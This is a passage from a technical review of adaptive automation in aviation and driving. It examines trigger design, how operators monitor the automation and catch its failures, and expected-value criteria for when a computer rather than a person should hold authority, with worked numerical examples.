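### Waiting for a second detection

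A designer could require two detections in a row before the computer acts. If the errors are independent and the operator's condition stays the same for both windows, the classifier detects real overload twice with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and gives two false detections with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01.

- Correct triggers: 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.0405
- False triggers: 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095

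The correct share rises from 32% to 81%, but the computer acts at least one window later. It also misses 19% of the overloads that last two windows, compared with 1% for a computer that acts on a single detection.

In practice, successive errors are rarely independent, because whatever caused the first is usually still present. A loose electrode stays loose, and a hot cockpit keeps the pilot's heart rate up. Suppose one error makes another in the next window 60% likely instead of 10%. The chance of two false detections is then 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06, and the chance of two correct ones is 0.86.

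- Correct triggers: 0.05 × 0.86 = 0.043
- False triggers: 0.95 × 0.06 = 0.057

Now only 43% are correct. In the extreme case of the five pilots whose classifier never changed its answer, a second reading adds no information. Overlapping windows make the problem worse. If the computer analyses the last 30 seconds and updates its answer every second, two successive answers share 29 seconds of data.

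Adding a second kind of sensor has a similar limit. Heat can raise both heart rate and skin conductance, so their agreement is weak evidence of overload. Vogl warns that a system may appear confident because several measurements changed together, even though they share a disturbance or respond to the same general demand.

### Rapid switching around a threshold

A trigger with a single threshold can also pass a task back and forth between the operator and the computer. Suppose the computer estimates workload on a scale from 0 to 100 every ten seconds, takes over a task when the estimate is above 70, and returns it when the estimate is below 70. If the operator's workload stays at 70 and random errors push each estimate above or below 70 with equal probability, the task changes hands every 20 seconds on average.

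Reallocating a task can cause the same problem even if the estimates are perfect. If the operator's workload is 75 with the task and 60 without it, the computer takes the task at 75, measures 60, and gives the task back. The workload returns to 75 and the cycle repeats. A trigger that predicts overload by assuming current conditions will continue misses this effect, because its own action changes those conditions.

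Each switch requires the operator to notice who now has the task and, if it has come back, to find out what state it is in. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) reports a study by Parasuraman and colleagues in which switching was slower. Subjects did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one of them automated for the next ten, and then took it back. Their manual performance showed no decline afterwards. Morrison calls these cycles short, but they were 30 times longer than the average interval in the example above. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) came much closer to that interval, testing cycles of 15, 30 and 60 seconds. However, fixed cycles are easier to anticipate than switches caused by random errors in an estimate.

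### Separate thresholds and minimum dwell times

The usual remedy for rapid switching is to set one threshold for taking a task and a lower one for returning it. This technique, called hysteresis, also keeps household thermostats from turning the heating on and off continually.

In the example, the computer could take the task when the workload rises above 70 and return it only when the workload falls below 50. If it takes the task at 75, the workload drops to 60, so the computer keeps the task. It returns the task once other demands have eased and the workload is just under 50. The task then adds 15 points, which brings the workload to about 65, still below 70.

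The gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the task's effect on workload, with some margin for errors in the estimate. If the lower threshold were 58, the operator would get the task back when their workload fell just below 58, but the task would raise it to almost 73 and they would lose the task again. But a wide gap keeps the task automated for longer than necessary. With the lower threshold at 50, an operator whose workload is steady at 52 would not get the task back, even though it would raise their workload to only 67. The effect of a task also differs between people, so a gap that suits one operator may be too narrow for another.

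Another way to limit switching is to set a minimum dwell time, which is how long the computer must wait after each switch before it may switch again. A dwell time of two minutes allows at most 30 switches an hour, however erratic the estimate is. The drawback is that if the operator becomes overloaded ten seconds after getting a task back, the computer cannot help for another 110 seconds.

Detection also takes time. Because the computer uses 30-second windows and requires two detections, it needs at least a minute to respond to a sudden overload, and up to 90 seconds if the overload begins just after a window starts. The terrain warning system described earlier warns only 20 to 30 seconds before a potential conflict. A workload trigger this slow would act too late in a terrain emergency, though it could respond to fatigue that builds up over an hour.

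Designers can reduce the delay by applying the dwell time only to returning a task. The computer can then take a task as soon as it detects overload, but must keep it for at least a minute. This helps an overloaded operator sooner, but it also prolongs the effect of every false trigger. If the computer acts on a single detection from the 90% classifier, an operator who is never overloaded would still be without the task for at least 10 minutes of every hour.

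## What monitoring costs the operator and how many failures it catches

Some trigger failures get past every check that designers build into the system. Only the operator, who has other work to do, can catch these. Experiments give some idea of how much attention this monitoring takes and how often it succeeds, but few of them studied a trigger that failed.

### Watching reallocations and managing them

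In 2001, Kaber, Riley, Tan and Endsley distinguished two demands on the operator. If the computer decides when to shift tasks between itself and the operator, the operator has to keep track of what it has done and judge whether it was right. This monitoring burden takes attention and effort on top of the operator's own tasks. If the operator makes the decision, or has to approve the computer's suggestions, the effort goes into managing the changes instead.

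Kaber and Riley's 1999 experiment, mentioned earlier, suggests that the burden on the operator can be substantial. Subjects did a simulated control task while watching a gauge, and the computer used their performance on the gauge task to decide when they needed help with the control task. The aim was to keep gauge performance within 20% of the optimum, but subjects only came within about 30%. When the computer did the whole control task, they came within 5%.

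Kaber and Riley attributed the shortfall to the attention that subjects spent on monitoring or managing the reallocations. This is plausible, because the 5% result shows that the gauge was easy to watch for someone with little else to do. But subjects under full automation also had no periods of manual control, and they never had to work out what state the main task was in when it came back to them. The trigger also responded to poor gauge performance, so performance had to decline somewhat before any help arrived. The gap between 5% and 30% combines all these effects. To separate them, an experimenter could give a second group the same changes at the same moments but announce each one in advance. That group would do as much manual work but have much less to keep track of.

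In *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002) tested automation that operators did not have to manage. Forty students, divided into five groups, found simulated aircraft on a radar display and cleared them for landing while watching a gauge. In four of the groups, the computer automated part of the main task whenever a student's gauge score fell one standard deviation below that student's average in training, and returned that part when the score rose one standard deviation above the average. The students could not control these changes and received no warning of them.

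The four groups generally handled more aircraft than the fifth, which worked entirely by hand, but they did not rate their overall workload significantly higher or lower than the fifth group did. The effort of keeping track of the changes may have offset the work the automation saved. The automation was also on only 26% of the time on average, and with eight students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

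One form of help, a table listing each aircraft's speed, distance and risk of collision, seems to have increased the load. Students watched the gauge less well with the table than without it, probably because they spent so long studying the table. The trigger was designed on the assumption that help would improve the gauge score. Because the table lowered the score instead, the score was unlikely to rise far enough for the computer to remove the table.

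Managing reallocations may harm performance less than designers expect. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, compared a computer that imposed changes with one that suggested them and waited for the subject to accept. He expected the extra step to harm performance when the automation supported analysis or decisions, but found no sign of this in 40 subjects. While the automation was on, subjects did better at the main task if the computer had suggested it rather than imposed it. They may have accepted help when it suited them. A suggestion also tells the operator about the change, which might otherwise go unnoticed for a while.

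Neither experiment required subjects to judge whether the computer's decisions were right, which is probably the part of monitoring that takes the most effort. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help than without it, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer's decisions added to their workload. An operator who checks a trigger by judging the same condition would have the same added workload.

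### Why watching is hard work

Psychologists study monitoring with vigilance tasks, in which a person looks or listens for rare signals over a long period. People detect fewer signals as time goes on, an effect known as the vigilance decrement. Researchers long regarded these tasks as undemanding and attributed the decrement to a loss of alertness from too little stimulation.

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews reached the opposite conclusion in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), after reviewing experiments on different types of task, along with workload ratings, measurements of brain activity and reports of stress. Grier and colleagues (2003) also describe a substantial workload, and think the evidence fits a decline in the mental resources needed for the task better than a decline in alertness.

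Researchers still dispute the explanation. Helton and Russell (2015) contrast this resource theory, in which the watcher is overloaded, with theories that blame boredom or monotony. The dispute matters for the design of adaptive automation, because a computer that hands watchers another task when little is happening could keep them alert if they are bored but make them miss more if their mental resources are running out.

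These vigilance experiments show that designers cannot treat watching as rest. A computer that takes over a task but leaves the operator to supervise it may reduce the operator's effort less than it reduces manual work. The results do not show how much workload a trigger would add in a cockpit or control room, because people in a typical vigilance experiment watch continuously and do nothing else. An operator is more likely to glance at the automation between other tasks, which takes little effort unless the glances have to be frequent or come at a bad time.

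### Evidence that adaptive automation lowers workload

Other experiments found that adaptive automation does reduce workload. In a 1997 study by Hilburn and others, which Kaber and colleagues summarise, experienced air traffic controllers managed simulated arrivals. A computer calculated flight paths and advised on conflicts all the time, only when traffic was heavy (the adaptive condition), or not at all. The controllers' mental workload increased least in the adaptive condition.

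*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis that pools 35 studies, reports the same tendency. Average workload was about half a standard deviation lower with adaptive automation (a Hedges' *g* of about 0.50). If workload follows a normal distribution, a person chosen at random from the adaptive condition would have a lower workload than one from the comparison condition about 64% of the time.

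There are good reasons not to rely on this figure. Johnson does not list the 35 studies, and the paper has only 22 references, some of them to books and reviews. Two of the studies she cites for the effect on workload are missing from the references. She says she measured how much the results varied between studies but does not report the figures. The confidence intervals for performance, safety and workload all extend 0.25 on either side of the estimate, which would be surprising if different sets of studies had measured each outcome.

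Johnson combines studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation and studies that compared it with manual control. Almost any useful automation lowers workload compared with doing everything by hand, so part of the 0.50 may have nothing to do with adaptation. She also includes systems in which the user makes the changes, and those have no trigger to monitor.

Among the studies Johnson describes, De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) found that people supervising robots had a lower workload with adaptive help than with fixed automation or none. But experiments by Sauer and colleagues sometimes found more perceived workload, fatigue and anxiety when the computer stepped in after poor performance than when it responded to an event or left the choice to the operator. Johnson suggests that operators may worry about losing the task whenever they falter.

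The results for and against are easier to reconcile if relief from a task and the burden of monitoring are separate effects. Hilburn's controllers got help when they were busy and, as far as Kaber and colleagues describe the study, did not have to watch for badly timed help. Johnson lists sensor faults and rare events among the things future experiments should test. The evidence therefore supports the claim that adaptive automation can reduce workload for an operator who trusts the trigger. It has little bearing on an operator who is responsible for catching the trigger's mistakes, the case that concerned Inagaki.

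### Bainbridge's irony

Operators might not be able to check an automatic system even if they had attention to spare. Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote mainly about process plants, pointed out that designers install such a system because it can do the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is working properly.

Bainbridge gave two reasons why monitoring automated decisions is difficult. First, to recognise a wrong action, the operator has to know the right one, which can require special training or displays when the correct behaviour changes over time. Second, a computer can weigh more information than a person can, more quickly and against more exact criteria, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the designers used a computer because human judgement was not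 good enough, that judgement is a poor standard for accepting or rejecting the computer's decisions. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

Operators can check some triggers, so "impossible" is too strong. In clear weather, a pilot who sees no mountain ahead can easily tell that a terrain trigger has taken control by mistake. The pilot has information that the computer lacks and doesn't need to repeat its calculation. At night or in cloud, when a terrain trigger is most useful, the pilot depends on the same altitude readings and terrain data as the computer, and Bainbridge's objection applies in full.

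When judging a workload trigger, operators know how busy they feel, which the computer can only estimate. But people can misjudge their own capacity, and an overloaded operator may be slow to realise it. So if the operator and the computer disagree, either could be wrong.

The usual remedy for poor monitoring is an alarm, and Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm stops working. She also rejects the old practice of having operators write down readings at regular intervals to keep them attentive, because people can copy numbers without taking in what they mean. Automatic control can even hide a failure by compensating for it until it no longer can, as the autopilot did at Amsterdam.

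### How often people notice a failure

The best-known experiment on monitoring automation is reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In a simple flight simulation, 40 subjects steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The subjects were supposed to notice the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability, defined as the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at a high or low level for some subjects and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. Each subject did four 30-minute sessions.

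After about 20 minutes, subjects whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than subjects whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, subjects detected failures very efficiently in both conditions. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them because they were attending to something else. They apparently saw less reason to check the automation when its reliability was constant.

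In *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on detecting failures, Gawron (2019) reports detection rates from work by Parasuraman and others. Subjects who monitored an engine display by hand while doing two other tasks detected 70% of the malfunctions. When automation did the monitoring and subjects only had to back it up, they detected fewer than 40% of the malfunctions it missed. Pilots detected fewer than 60% of them. The detection rate also fell as the automation became more reliable.

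How many failures operators catch depends heavily on how noticeable the failures are. In a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and others, pilots on final approach missed 5 of 216 failures (about 2%) in which the autopilot slowly steered the aircraft off course. They missed 39 of 216 (18%) when the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft. On average, they took about 7 seconds to notice a drift and almost 16 seconds to notice that the autopilot had stopped. A caution light reduced the number of misses.

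An average delay of 16 seconds is long for some triggers. The terrain warning system described earlier warns about 20 to 30 seconds before a potential conflict, so if the warning failed to come, a delay that long would use up more than half of the time. Some responses are also much slower than average. When Beringer and Harris tested 24 pilots in 1997, all of them noticed a sudden uncommanded roll within 5 seconds, but a slow drift in the attitude indicator went unnoticed for between 13 seconds and more than 4 minutes.

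Failures are also far more common in experiments than in service. Forty people who each complete four half-hour sessions give 80 hours of observation. A trigger that failed once per 1,000 hours would probably not fail at all in that time, so experimenters have to make failures happen much more often. If people detect a smaller share of failures as reliability rises, laboratory results are likely to overestimate the share they would detect with a reliable trigger in service.

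### Monitoring compared with doing the task

Adaptive automation repeatedly moves people between doing a task and watching the computer do it, so it matters which role makes them better at noticing failures. Gawron recounts early experiments that gave contradictory answers. Ephrath and Curry (1977) had 15 professional pilots land a simulator in zero visibility while the autopilot controlled both axes of movement, one or neither. The pilots missed failures only in an axis they were flying by hand. But in a series of experiments with a simpler tracking task, Kessel and Wickens consistently found that people controlling the system noticed failures faster and more accurately than people only watching it.

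Rouse proposed in 1981 that controlling a system helps an operator detect a failure if doing so provides cues to the failure and the operator has enough attention left to use them. Otherwise, controlling it only uses up attention. This explanation fits both sets of results, since landing an aircraft without being able to see out is much harder than a tracking task.

Whether an operator catches a trigger's error depends on the kind of cue available as well as the workload. Flying by hand helps a pilot feel when the controls are responding strangely, but not notice that a ridge is missing from the terrain database or that a classifier has mistaken heat for stress. A pilot who flies by hand to stay alert may therefore get better at catching some failures but no better at catching a wrong reallocation.

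The type of extra work also matters. Wickens and Kessel found in 1980 that mental arithmetic impaired failure detection by people who were watching, but a second tracking task did not. For people in manual control, tracking impaired detection and arithmetic did not. Someone monitoring a trigger while calculating a new route could therefore miss a failure they would notice while steering.

### When missing a failure is complacency

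Complacency means checking automation less often than its actual reliability warrants. A missed failure does not prove complacency, because even a sensible operator does not check all the time.

Suppose a trigger fails once per 1,000 hours on average, and the operator can prevent any harm by noticing within 30 seconds. To catch every failure, the operator would have to check every 30 seconds, or 120,000 times in 1,000 hours. If each check takes 2 seconds, the operator would spend about 67 hours checking per failure caught.

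Checking less often doesn't reduce the hours of checking per failure caught. An operator who checks every 5 minutes spends only about 7 hours checking but catches only one failure in ten, so each failure caught still takes 67 hours. If the trigger becomes ten times more reliable, this rises to 670 hours. Checking is easily worth the effort if a failure could destroy an aircraft, provided that it doesn't take attention from something equally dangerous. It would be a waste if the failure only made a routine task arrive a minute early.

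A fair test for complacency therefore needs a standard for how often people should check, given the failure rate, the harm from missed failures and their other duties. A count of missed failures does not provide that standard. The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues still gives some evidence of complacency, because one version of the constant-reliability automation was consistently poor, and more frequent checks would have helped there. But the subjects also had to manage steering and fuel, and the detection results alone do not show how much performance on those tasks they should have given up to monitor better.

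After an accident, an investigator who knows that the automation failed can easily see when the operator should have looked. To the operator, that moment seemed like thousands of others in which looking would have revealed nothing. Before the Amsterdam accident, crews had always coped with false radio heights, so past flights gave pilots little reason to check more often.

### False triggers and missed triggers

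Unlike a missed trigger, a false trigger gives the operator something to notice. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, the automatic routine's failures were misses, and the autopilots that quietly stopped controlling in 1968 posed a similar problem. Detection rates from such studies are therefore a better guide to missed triggers than to false ones.

Repeated failures also change how people respond to the automation. Researchers call acting on a signal *compliance*, and doing other work while there is no signal *reliance*. False triggers mainly weaken compliance. An operator who has repeatedly lost tasks for no reason may start to reverse every reallocation, including the ones that are needed. Missed triggers mainly weaken reliance, because an operator who has seen the computer miss an emergency will start to watch for emergencies too. This makes the next miss easier to catch,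 but it also brings back work the automation was supposed to remove.

The effects sometimes overlap. Gawron describes a 2000 experiment in which Kerstholt and Passenier had 39 maritime studies students diagnose disturbances in a ship's systems. When some of the alarms were false, the students checked the automated systems more often, as if they had become less willing to rely on them. They also took longer to solve problems, partly because they dealt with one at a time while others waited.

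Wickens and Dixon estimated in a widely cited 2007 review that such aids are worse than none when their reliability falls below about 70%. Designers often use this figure as a rule of thumb, but it is difficult to apply to a trigger. The overload classifier in the previous section was right in 90% of time windows, well above the threshold, yet two-thirds of its triggers were false because overload was rare. A computer that never triggered would have been right in 95% of windows. Designers can't tell from a single percentage whether a trigger is good enough unless that percentage also reflects how common the condition is.

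Recent live tests of classifiers do not show a sharp change at 70% either. Van Weelden's flight trainer brought no measurable benefit, even though its classifier was 78% accurate in development. The classifier in Szczepaniak's virtual reality game was right far less often, yet the players did no worse. Neither is a clean test of the threshold, because both systems adjusted task difficulty rather than diagnosing faults, and the game's classifier chose among three answers. But the results suggest that the harm from a wrong answer matters at least as much as the percentage of right ones.

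What the automation provides also matters. In a 1990 experiment cited by Kaber and colleagues, Crocoll and Coury gave people information about a situation, a recommended decision, or both. When the automation was unreliable, people given only the information did best. They still had to decide for themselves, which may have made it easier to notice that something was wrong. When a trigger has already reassigned the task, the operator has less chance to notice a problem.

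Above any such threshold, better automation creates a different problem. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey found, in Johnson's summary, that higher degrees of automation improve routine performance and reduce workload, but leave people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails. Their analysis covered fixed automation. Adaptive automation might do better, because people regularly get the task back. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found that it helped operators recognise and recover from automation failures, but described the research as limited. Johnson also reports a modest improvement in safety measures, but this result has the same methodological weaknesses as her workload result.

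These findings mostly concern failures of the automation that does the task. If an autopilot fails, a pilot who has recently been flying by hand knows how the aircraft should behave. But that practice does not necessarily help the pilot recognise a trigger failure, in which the autopilot may be working perfectly but has control at the wrong time.

### What a human monitor adds to reliability

The effect of monitoring on the whole system depends on two numbers, how often the trigger fails and what fraction of its failures the operator catches in time. If the trigger fails *f* times per hour and the operator catches a fraction *c*, then the rate of uncaught failures is:

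*f* × (1 − *c*)

If a trigger fails once per 1,000 hours and the operator catches half of the failures, the rate of uncaught failures is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 per hour, or one per 2,000 hours. This doubles the interval between harmful failures, so even a mediocre monitor is worth having if monitoring takes little effort.

An operator who doubles the reliability of one trigger may not do the same for a better one, because people may catch a smaller share of failures as failures become rarer. The table below illustrates this effect. Its catch rates are invented, but the experiments suggest that the rates do fall.

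| Trigger fails once every | Share of failures caught | One uncaught failure every | Improvement due to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 90% | 100 hours | 10 times |
| 100 hours | 70% | 333 hours | 3.3 times |
| 1,000 hours | 50% | 2,000 hours | 2 times |
| 10,000 hours | 20% | 12,500 hours | 1.25 times |
| 100,000 hours | 5% | 105,000 hours | 1.05 times |

From the top row to the bottom, the trigger becomes 10,000 times more reliable, but the system becomes only about 1,050 times more reliable. In the last row, the operator adds almost nothing to reliability. Assuming in a safety case that the operator still provided the tenfold benefit measured with a poor trigger would overstate the time between uncaught failures by a factor of about 9.5.

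A small improvement in the trigger can make the system less reliable. Suppose engineers lengthen the interval between failures from 1,000 to 1,500 hours, and operators catch 20% of failures instead of 50% because they see fewer of them. The interval between uncaught failures then falls from 2,000 hours to 1,875. This can happen only if the improvement is smaller than the benefit the operators used to provide. In this example they had doubled the interval, so a trigger more than twice as reliable would leave the system better off even if they stopped checking altogether. Occasionally returning tasks to manual control, or training operators with deliberate failures, might slow the decline in the share of failures they catch.

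The formula also needs the operator's catch rate at the times when failures occur, which may differ from the average rate. Suppose the operator catches 80% of failures in quiet periods and 20% in busy ones. If failures are split equally between the two, the operator catches 50% overall. But a trigger for adaptive automation is needed mostly when the operator is busy, so most of its opportunities to fail come then. If 90% of failures happen in busy periods, the operator catches only 26%, and the interval between uncaught failures drops from 2,000 hours to about 1,350.

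The failures that reach the operator may also be unusually hard to recognise, because voting and sensor comparisons have already removed many of the obvious ones. Adding such checks makes failures rarer, but the operator will probably catch a smaller share of those that remain, so a catch rate measured before the checks were added no longer applies.

Finally, people who monitor a trigger sometimes overrule it when it is right. Suppose the trigger makes ten reallocations an hour and one in 10,000 is wrong, which again means one failure per 1,000 hours. If the operator wrongly reverses one in every 1,000 correct reallocations, they make about ten mistaken reversals in the same 1,000 hours. An operator who catches half of the trigger's failures therefore makes about 20 mistaken reversals for each failure caught. Whether the monitoring is still worthwhile depends on how the harm from a mistaken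 reversal compares with the harm from an uncaught failure.

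## When the computer should have authority although it can fail

Inagaki's objection starts from the fact that the computer can fail, but an operator who misses half of a trigger's failures and sometimes reverses its correct decisions can also fail. A person should therefore decide only if they would do better than the computer at that moment, or if their mistakes would do less harm.

### Comparing a fallible person with a fallible computer

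On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany although both carried the collision-avoidance system TCAS. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, recounts that TCAS had determined which aircraft should climb and which should descend. One crew descended as advised, but the other aircraft also descended, although its TCAS had advised the pilot to climb. TCAS could do nothing more because it only gives advice. Pilots receive this advice 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest to each other and should respond within 5 seconds.

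The collision alone does not show that TCAS should fly the aircraft. TCAS occasionally advises an unnecessary manoeuvre, and pilots can disregard the advice when they are sure it is wrong. If TCAS had control, it would carry out the unnecessary manoeuvres too. To choose between the designs, an engineer has to estimate how often each goes wrong and how much harm results.

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed a criterion for choosing whether the person or the computer should decide. It compares their expected values, meaning the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. The calculation requires the probabilities of a miss and of a false alarm for both the person and the computer. It also requires the prior probability of a failure, the losses from wrong decisions and the benefits of right ones, all of which are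 the same whoever decides.

These quantities are enough to derive a rule:

1. Let *p* be the probability that an emergency is present on a given occasion. The person misses an emergency with probability *m* and raises a false alarm with probability *f* when there is none. For the computer, the same probabilities are *m*′ and *f*′.
2. Let *M* be the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse the result is than if someone had caught the emergency. Let *F* be how much worse a false alarm is than correctly doing nothing.
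3. The person's average loss per occasion is *pmM* + (1 − *p*)*fF*. The computer's is *pm*′*M* + (1 − *p*)*f*′*F*.
4. The computer should decide if its average loss is smaller, which means that

*p*(*m* − *m*′)*M* > (1 − *p*)(*f*′ − *f*)*F*

The left side is the benefit of catching emergencies that the person would have missed, and the right side is the harm from the computer's additional false alarms.

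Suppose, using invented numbers, that an emergency is present on one occasion in 100. The person misses 20% of emergencies and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other occasions, while the computer misses 5% and raises a false alarm on 3%. Over 10,000 occasions, the computer misses 5 emergencies instead of 20, but it raises 297 false alarms instead of 99. That is 15 fewer misses and 198 more false alarms, so the computer should decide if a miss does more than about 13 times as much harm as a false alarm. If emergencies were ten times rarer, a miss would have to do about 133 times as much harm.

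A computer that sometimes fails should still make the decision if it makes fewer errors of both kinds than the person would. This holds however harmful each kind of error is.

The rule also favours the computer when its false alarms do almost no harm. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded immediately to a ground proximity warning but left the speed brake extended from the descent, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki thinks automatic retraction could have prevented the crash. He finds it hard to imagine a pilot wanting the speed brake and maximum thrust at the same time, so a computer that detects both would rarely retract the brake against the pilot's wishes. This is a good argument for giving the computer authority over that one action, provided it reads thrust and brake position correctly.

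Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss standards other than the average result. A designer might, for example, prefer the decision-maker whose worst mistake does less harm, even if its average result is poorer.

### Warning the driver or braking automatically

In many systems, the alternative to automatic action is a warning from the same computer. The person then makes the final decision but still depends on the computer to detect the danger. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares the two designs for a driver who has not braked although the car ahead is slowing rapidly.

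The computer first assesses whether the traffic situation is unsafe and, if so, whether the driver is braking, but either assessment can be wrong. If it detects an unsafe situation and no braking, it either warns the driver or applies the emergency brakes.

In the formulas below, U means that the situation really is unsafe and S that it is safe. A means that the driver is braking and NA that the driver is not. Quotation marks show the computer's judgement, so P("U" | U) is the probability that it judges an unsafe situation to be unsafe.

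- A warning prevents an accident with probability P("U" | U) × P("NA" | NA) × P(driver acts | warning).
- Automatic braking prevents one with probability P("U" | U) × P("NA" | NA).
- If the driver is already braking in an unsafe situation, the probability of unnecessary help is P("U" | U) × P("NA" | A) in both designs.
- If the situation is safe and the driver is not braking, the probability of a wrong intervention is P("U" | S) × P("NA" | NA) in both designs.

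Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the computer's two judgements fail independently. The model also assumes that the warning and the brakes work whenever the computer uses them.

Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that automatic braking always prevents accidents more effectively than a warning. This follows almost by definition, because their formula for braking is the formula for a warning with the driver's response removed. The harm from wrong interventions is harder to compare. These interventions are equally frequent in both designs but more serious when the car brakes. Inagaki and Sheridan discuss this harm but give no figures, so the following example uses invented ones.

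Suppose the computer detects 99% of unsafe situations and 98% of inactive drivers, and misclassifies one safe situation in 1,000 as unsafe. Suppose also that drivers respond in time to 80% of warnings.

- A warning prevents 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.8 = 77.6% of accidents.
- Automatic braking prevents 0.99 × 0.98 = 97.0%.

If only 100 of a million occasions on which the driver is not braking are unsafe, automatic braking prevents about 97 accidents and a warning about 78, a difference of 19. But the computer also intervenes wrongly in about 999,900 × 0.001 × 0.98 = 980 safe situations. Automatic braking is better only if the extra harm from a false braking, compared with a false warning, is less than about 1/50 of the harm from an accident.

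The main danger of false braking is that the car behind may hit the one that brakes. If this happened once in 1,000 false brakings, 980 of them would cause about one collision, far fewer than the 19 accidents prevented. If it happened once in 20, they would cause 49. Assuming the collisions are about as serious as the accidents, the decision therefore depends on how often false braking causes a collision. This rate cannot be calculated from the formulas, so a designer would need to measure it on real roads.

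The break-even point, as a fraction of the cost of an accident, is

(unsafe occasions ÷ safe occasions) × P("U" | U) × P(driver does not act | warning) ÷ P("U" | S)

The probability of recognising an inactive driver cancels out because it affects correct and wrong interventions equally. The table shows the effect of changing one of the other numbers.

| Change to the example | Extra accidents prevented by braking | False brakings | Highest acceptable extra cost of a false braking |
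|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 980 | 1/50 of an accident |
| Drivers respond to 95% of warnings | 5 | 980 | 1/200 |
| Drivers respond to 50% of warnings | 49 | 980 | 1/20 |
| Computer misjudges one safe situation in 10,000 | 19 | 98 | 1/5 |
| Unsafe occasions are ten times as common | 194 | 979 | 1/5 |

Automatic braking is easier to justify when drivers are less likely to respond to a warning, even though the computer is just as likely to fail. If almost all drivers acted on the warning, the same computer should probably only warn them.

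A computer can mistake fewer safe situations for dangerous ones if it waits and collects more information. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting harms the warning design, because drivers need some of the remaining time to understand the warning and act. Automatic brakes don't need that time, so a computer that brakes can wait longer than one that warns. The example understates this advantage because it uses the same rate of wrong interventions for both designs.

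Helping a driver who is already braking is a smaller problem. A car's electronics can easily detect whether the driver is using the brakes, so the computer should rarely get this wrong. When it does, a warning may confuse the driver, or the car may brake a little harder than the driver expected.

### When a driver comes to rely on the warning

A warning leaves authority with the driver, but the driver may start relying on it instead of watching for danger. In an experiment that Inagaki describes, 20 students used a simulated cruise control that could brake only gently, at up to 2.5 m/s². When the car ahead braked harder than this, the students had to brake themselves.

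In the first three trials, the students had no alerts and had to judge the behaviour of the car ahead themselves. In the next seven, the computer correctly alerted them each time the car braked hard. In the eleventh, the car braked hard but the computer gave no alert, and the students responded significantly later. By then they were relying on the alerts to know when to act, although they had the final decision throughout.

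In a 2004 computer simulation, Inagaki and Furukawa compared three ways of handling the same emergency. The first system only alerted the driver (level 4). The second alerted the driver and braked if the driver did not respond within a set time (level 6). The third alerted the driver and braked at the same moment (level 6.5). Inagaki and his colleagues added level 6.5 to the original scale to describe a computer that announces its action as it takes it.

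The simulated drivers became less vigilant when the road was quiet and the cruise control kept working well. The system that only alerted them had significantly more accidents than either of the other systems. This result depends on the researchers' rules for how drivers lose vigilance, but the students' late braking supports those rules.

### Blocking a lane change

The computer can also stop a person from acting. In Inagaki and Sheridan's second model, a driver is about to change lanes while a faster car approaches from behind in the next lane. The computer has to notice the driver's intention first, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then judge whether the lane change is safe. It can respond in three ways:

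- It warns the driver.
- It makes the steering wheel stiffer, but the driver can push through the resistance. Inagaki and Sheridan call this soft protection.
- It ignores the driver's steering for a while, and the driver cannot override it. This is hard protection.

A now means that the driver is starting a lane change, U that the change is unsafe, and S that it is safe. Hard protection prevents an accident with probability P("A" | A) × P("U" | U). For the other two designs, the probability is this product times the probability that the driver gives up the lane change after getting the warning or feeling the stiff wheel. When the lane change is safe, all three designs intervene wrongly with the same probability, P("A" | A) × P("U" | S).

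Suppose the computer detects 90% of intended lane changes, recognises 99% of unsafe ones and misjudges 5% of safe ones. In an unsafe lane change, 80% of drivers give up after a warning and 90% after feeling the stiff wheel. When the computer is wrong to resist, 90% of drivers push through. (These numbers are invented too.) Over 1,000 safe lane changes and 10 unsafe ones, the results are:

| Response | Accidents prevented | Safe lane changes the computer opposes | Safe lane changes abandoned |
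|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 7.1 | 45 | Depends on how many drivers obey |
| Soft protection | 8.0 | 45 | 4.5 |
| Hard protection | 8.9 | 45 | 45 |

Hard protection prevents about 0.9 more accidents than soft protection but blocks about 40 more safe lane changes. Hard protection is better if blocking a safe lane change does less than about 1/45 as much harm as an accident. Most drivers would lose only a few seconds, so hard protection could easily have the higher expected value. But if a driver is swerving around an obstacle, blocking the manoeuvre may cause an accident, and even a few such cases could reverse the result.

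Soft protection is useful only if drivers can tell the computer's mistakes from its correct interventions. In the example, they push through nine times as often when the computer is wrong, perhaps because they have checked the mirror themselves. If they pushed through equally often in both cases, they would cancel the same proportion of correct interventions as incorrect ones.

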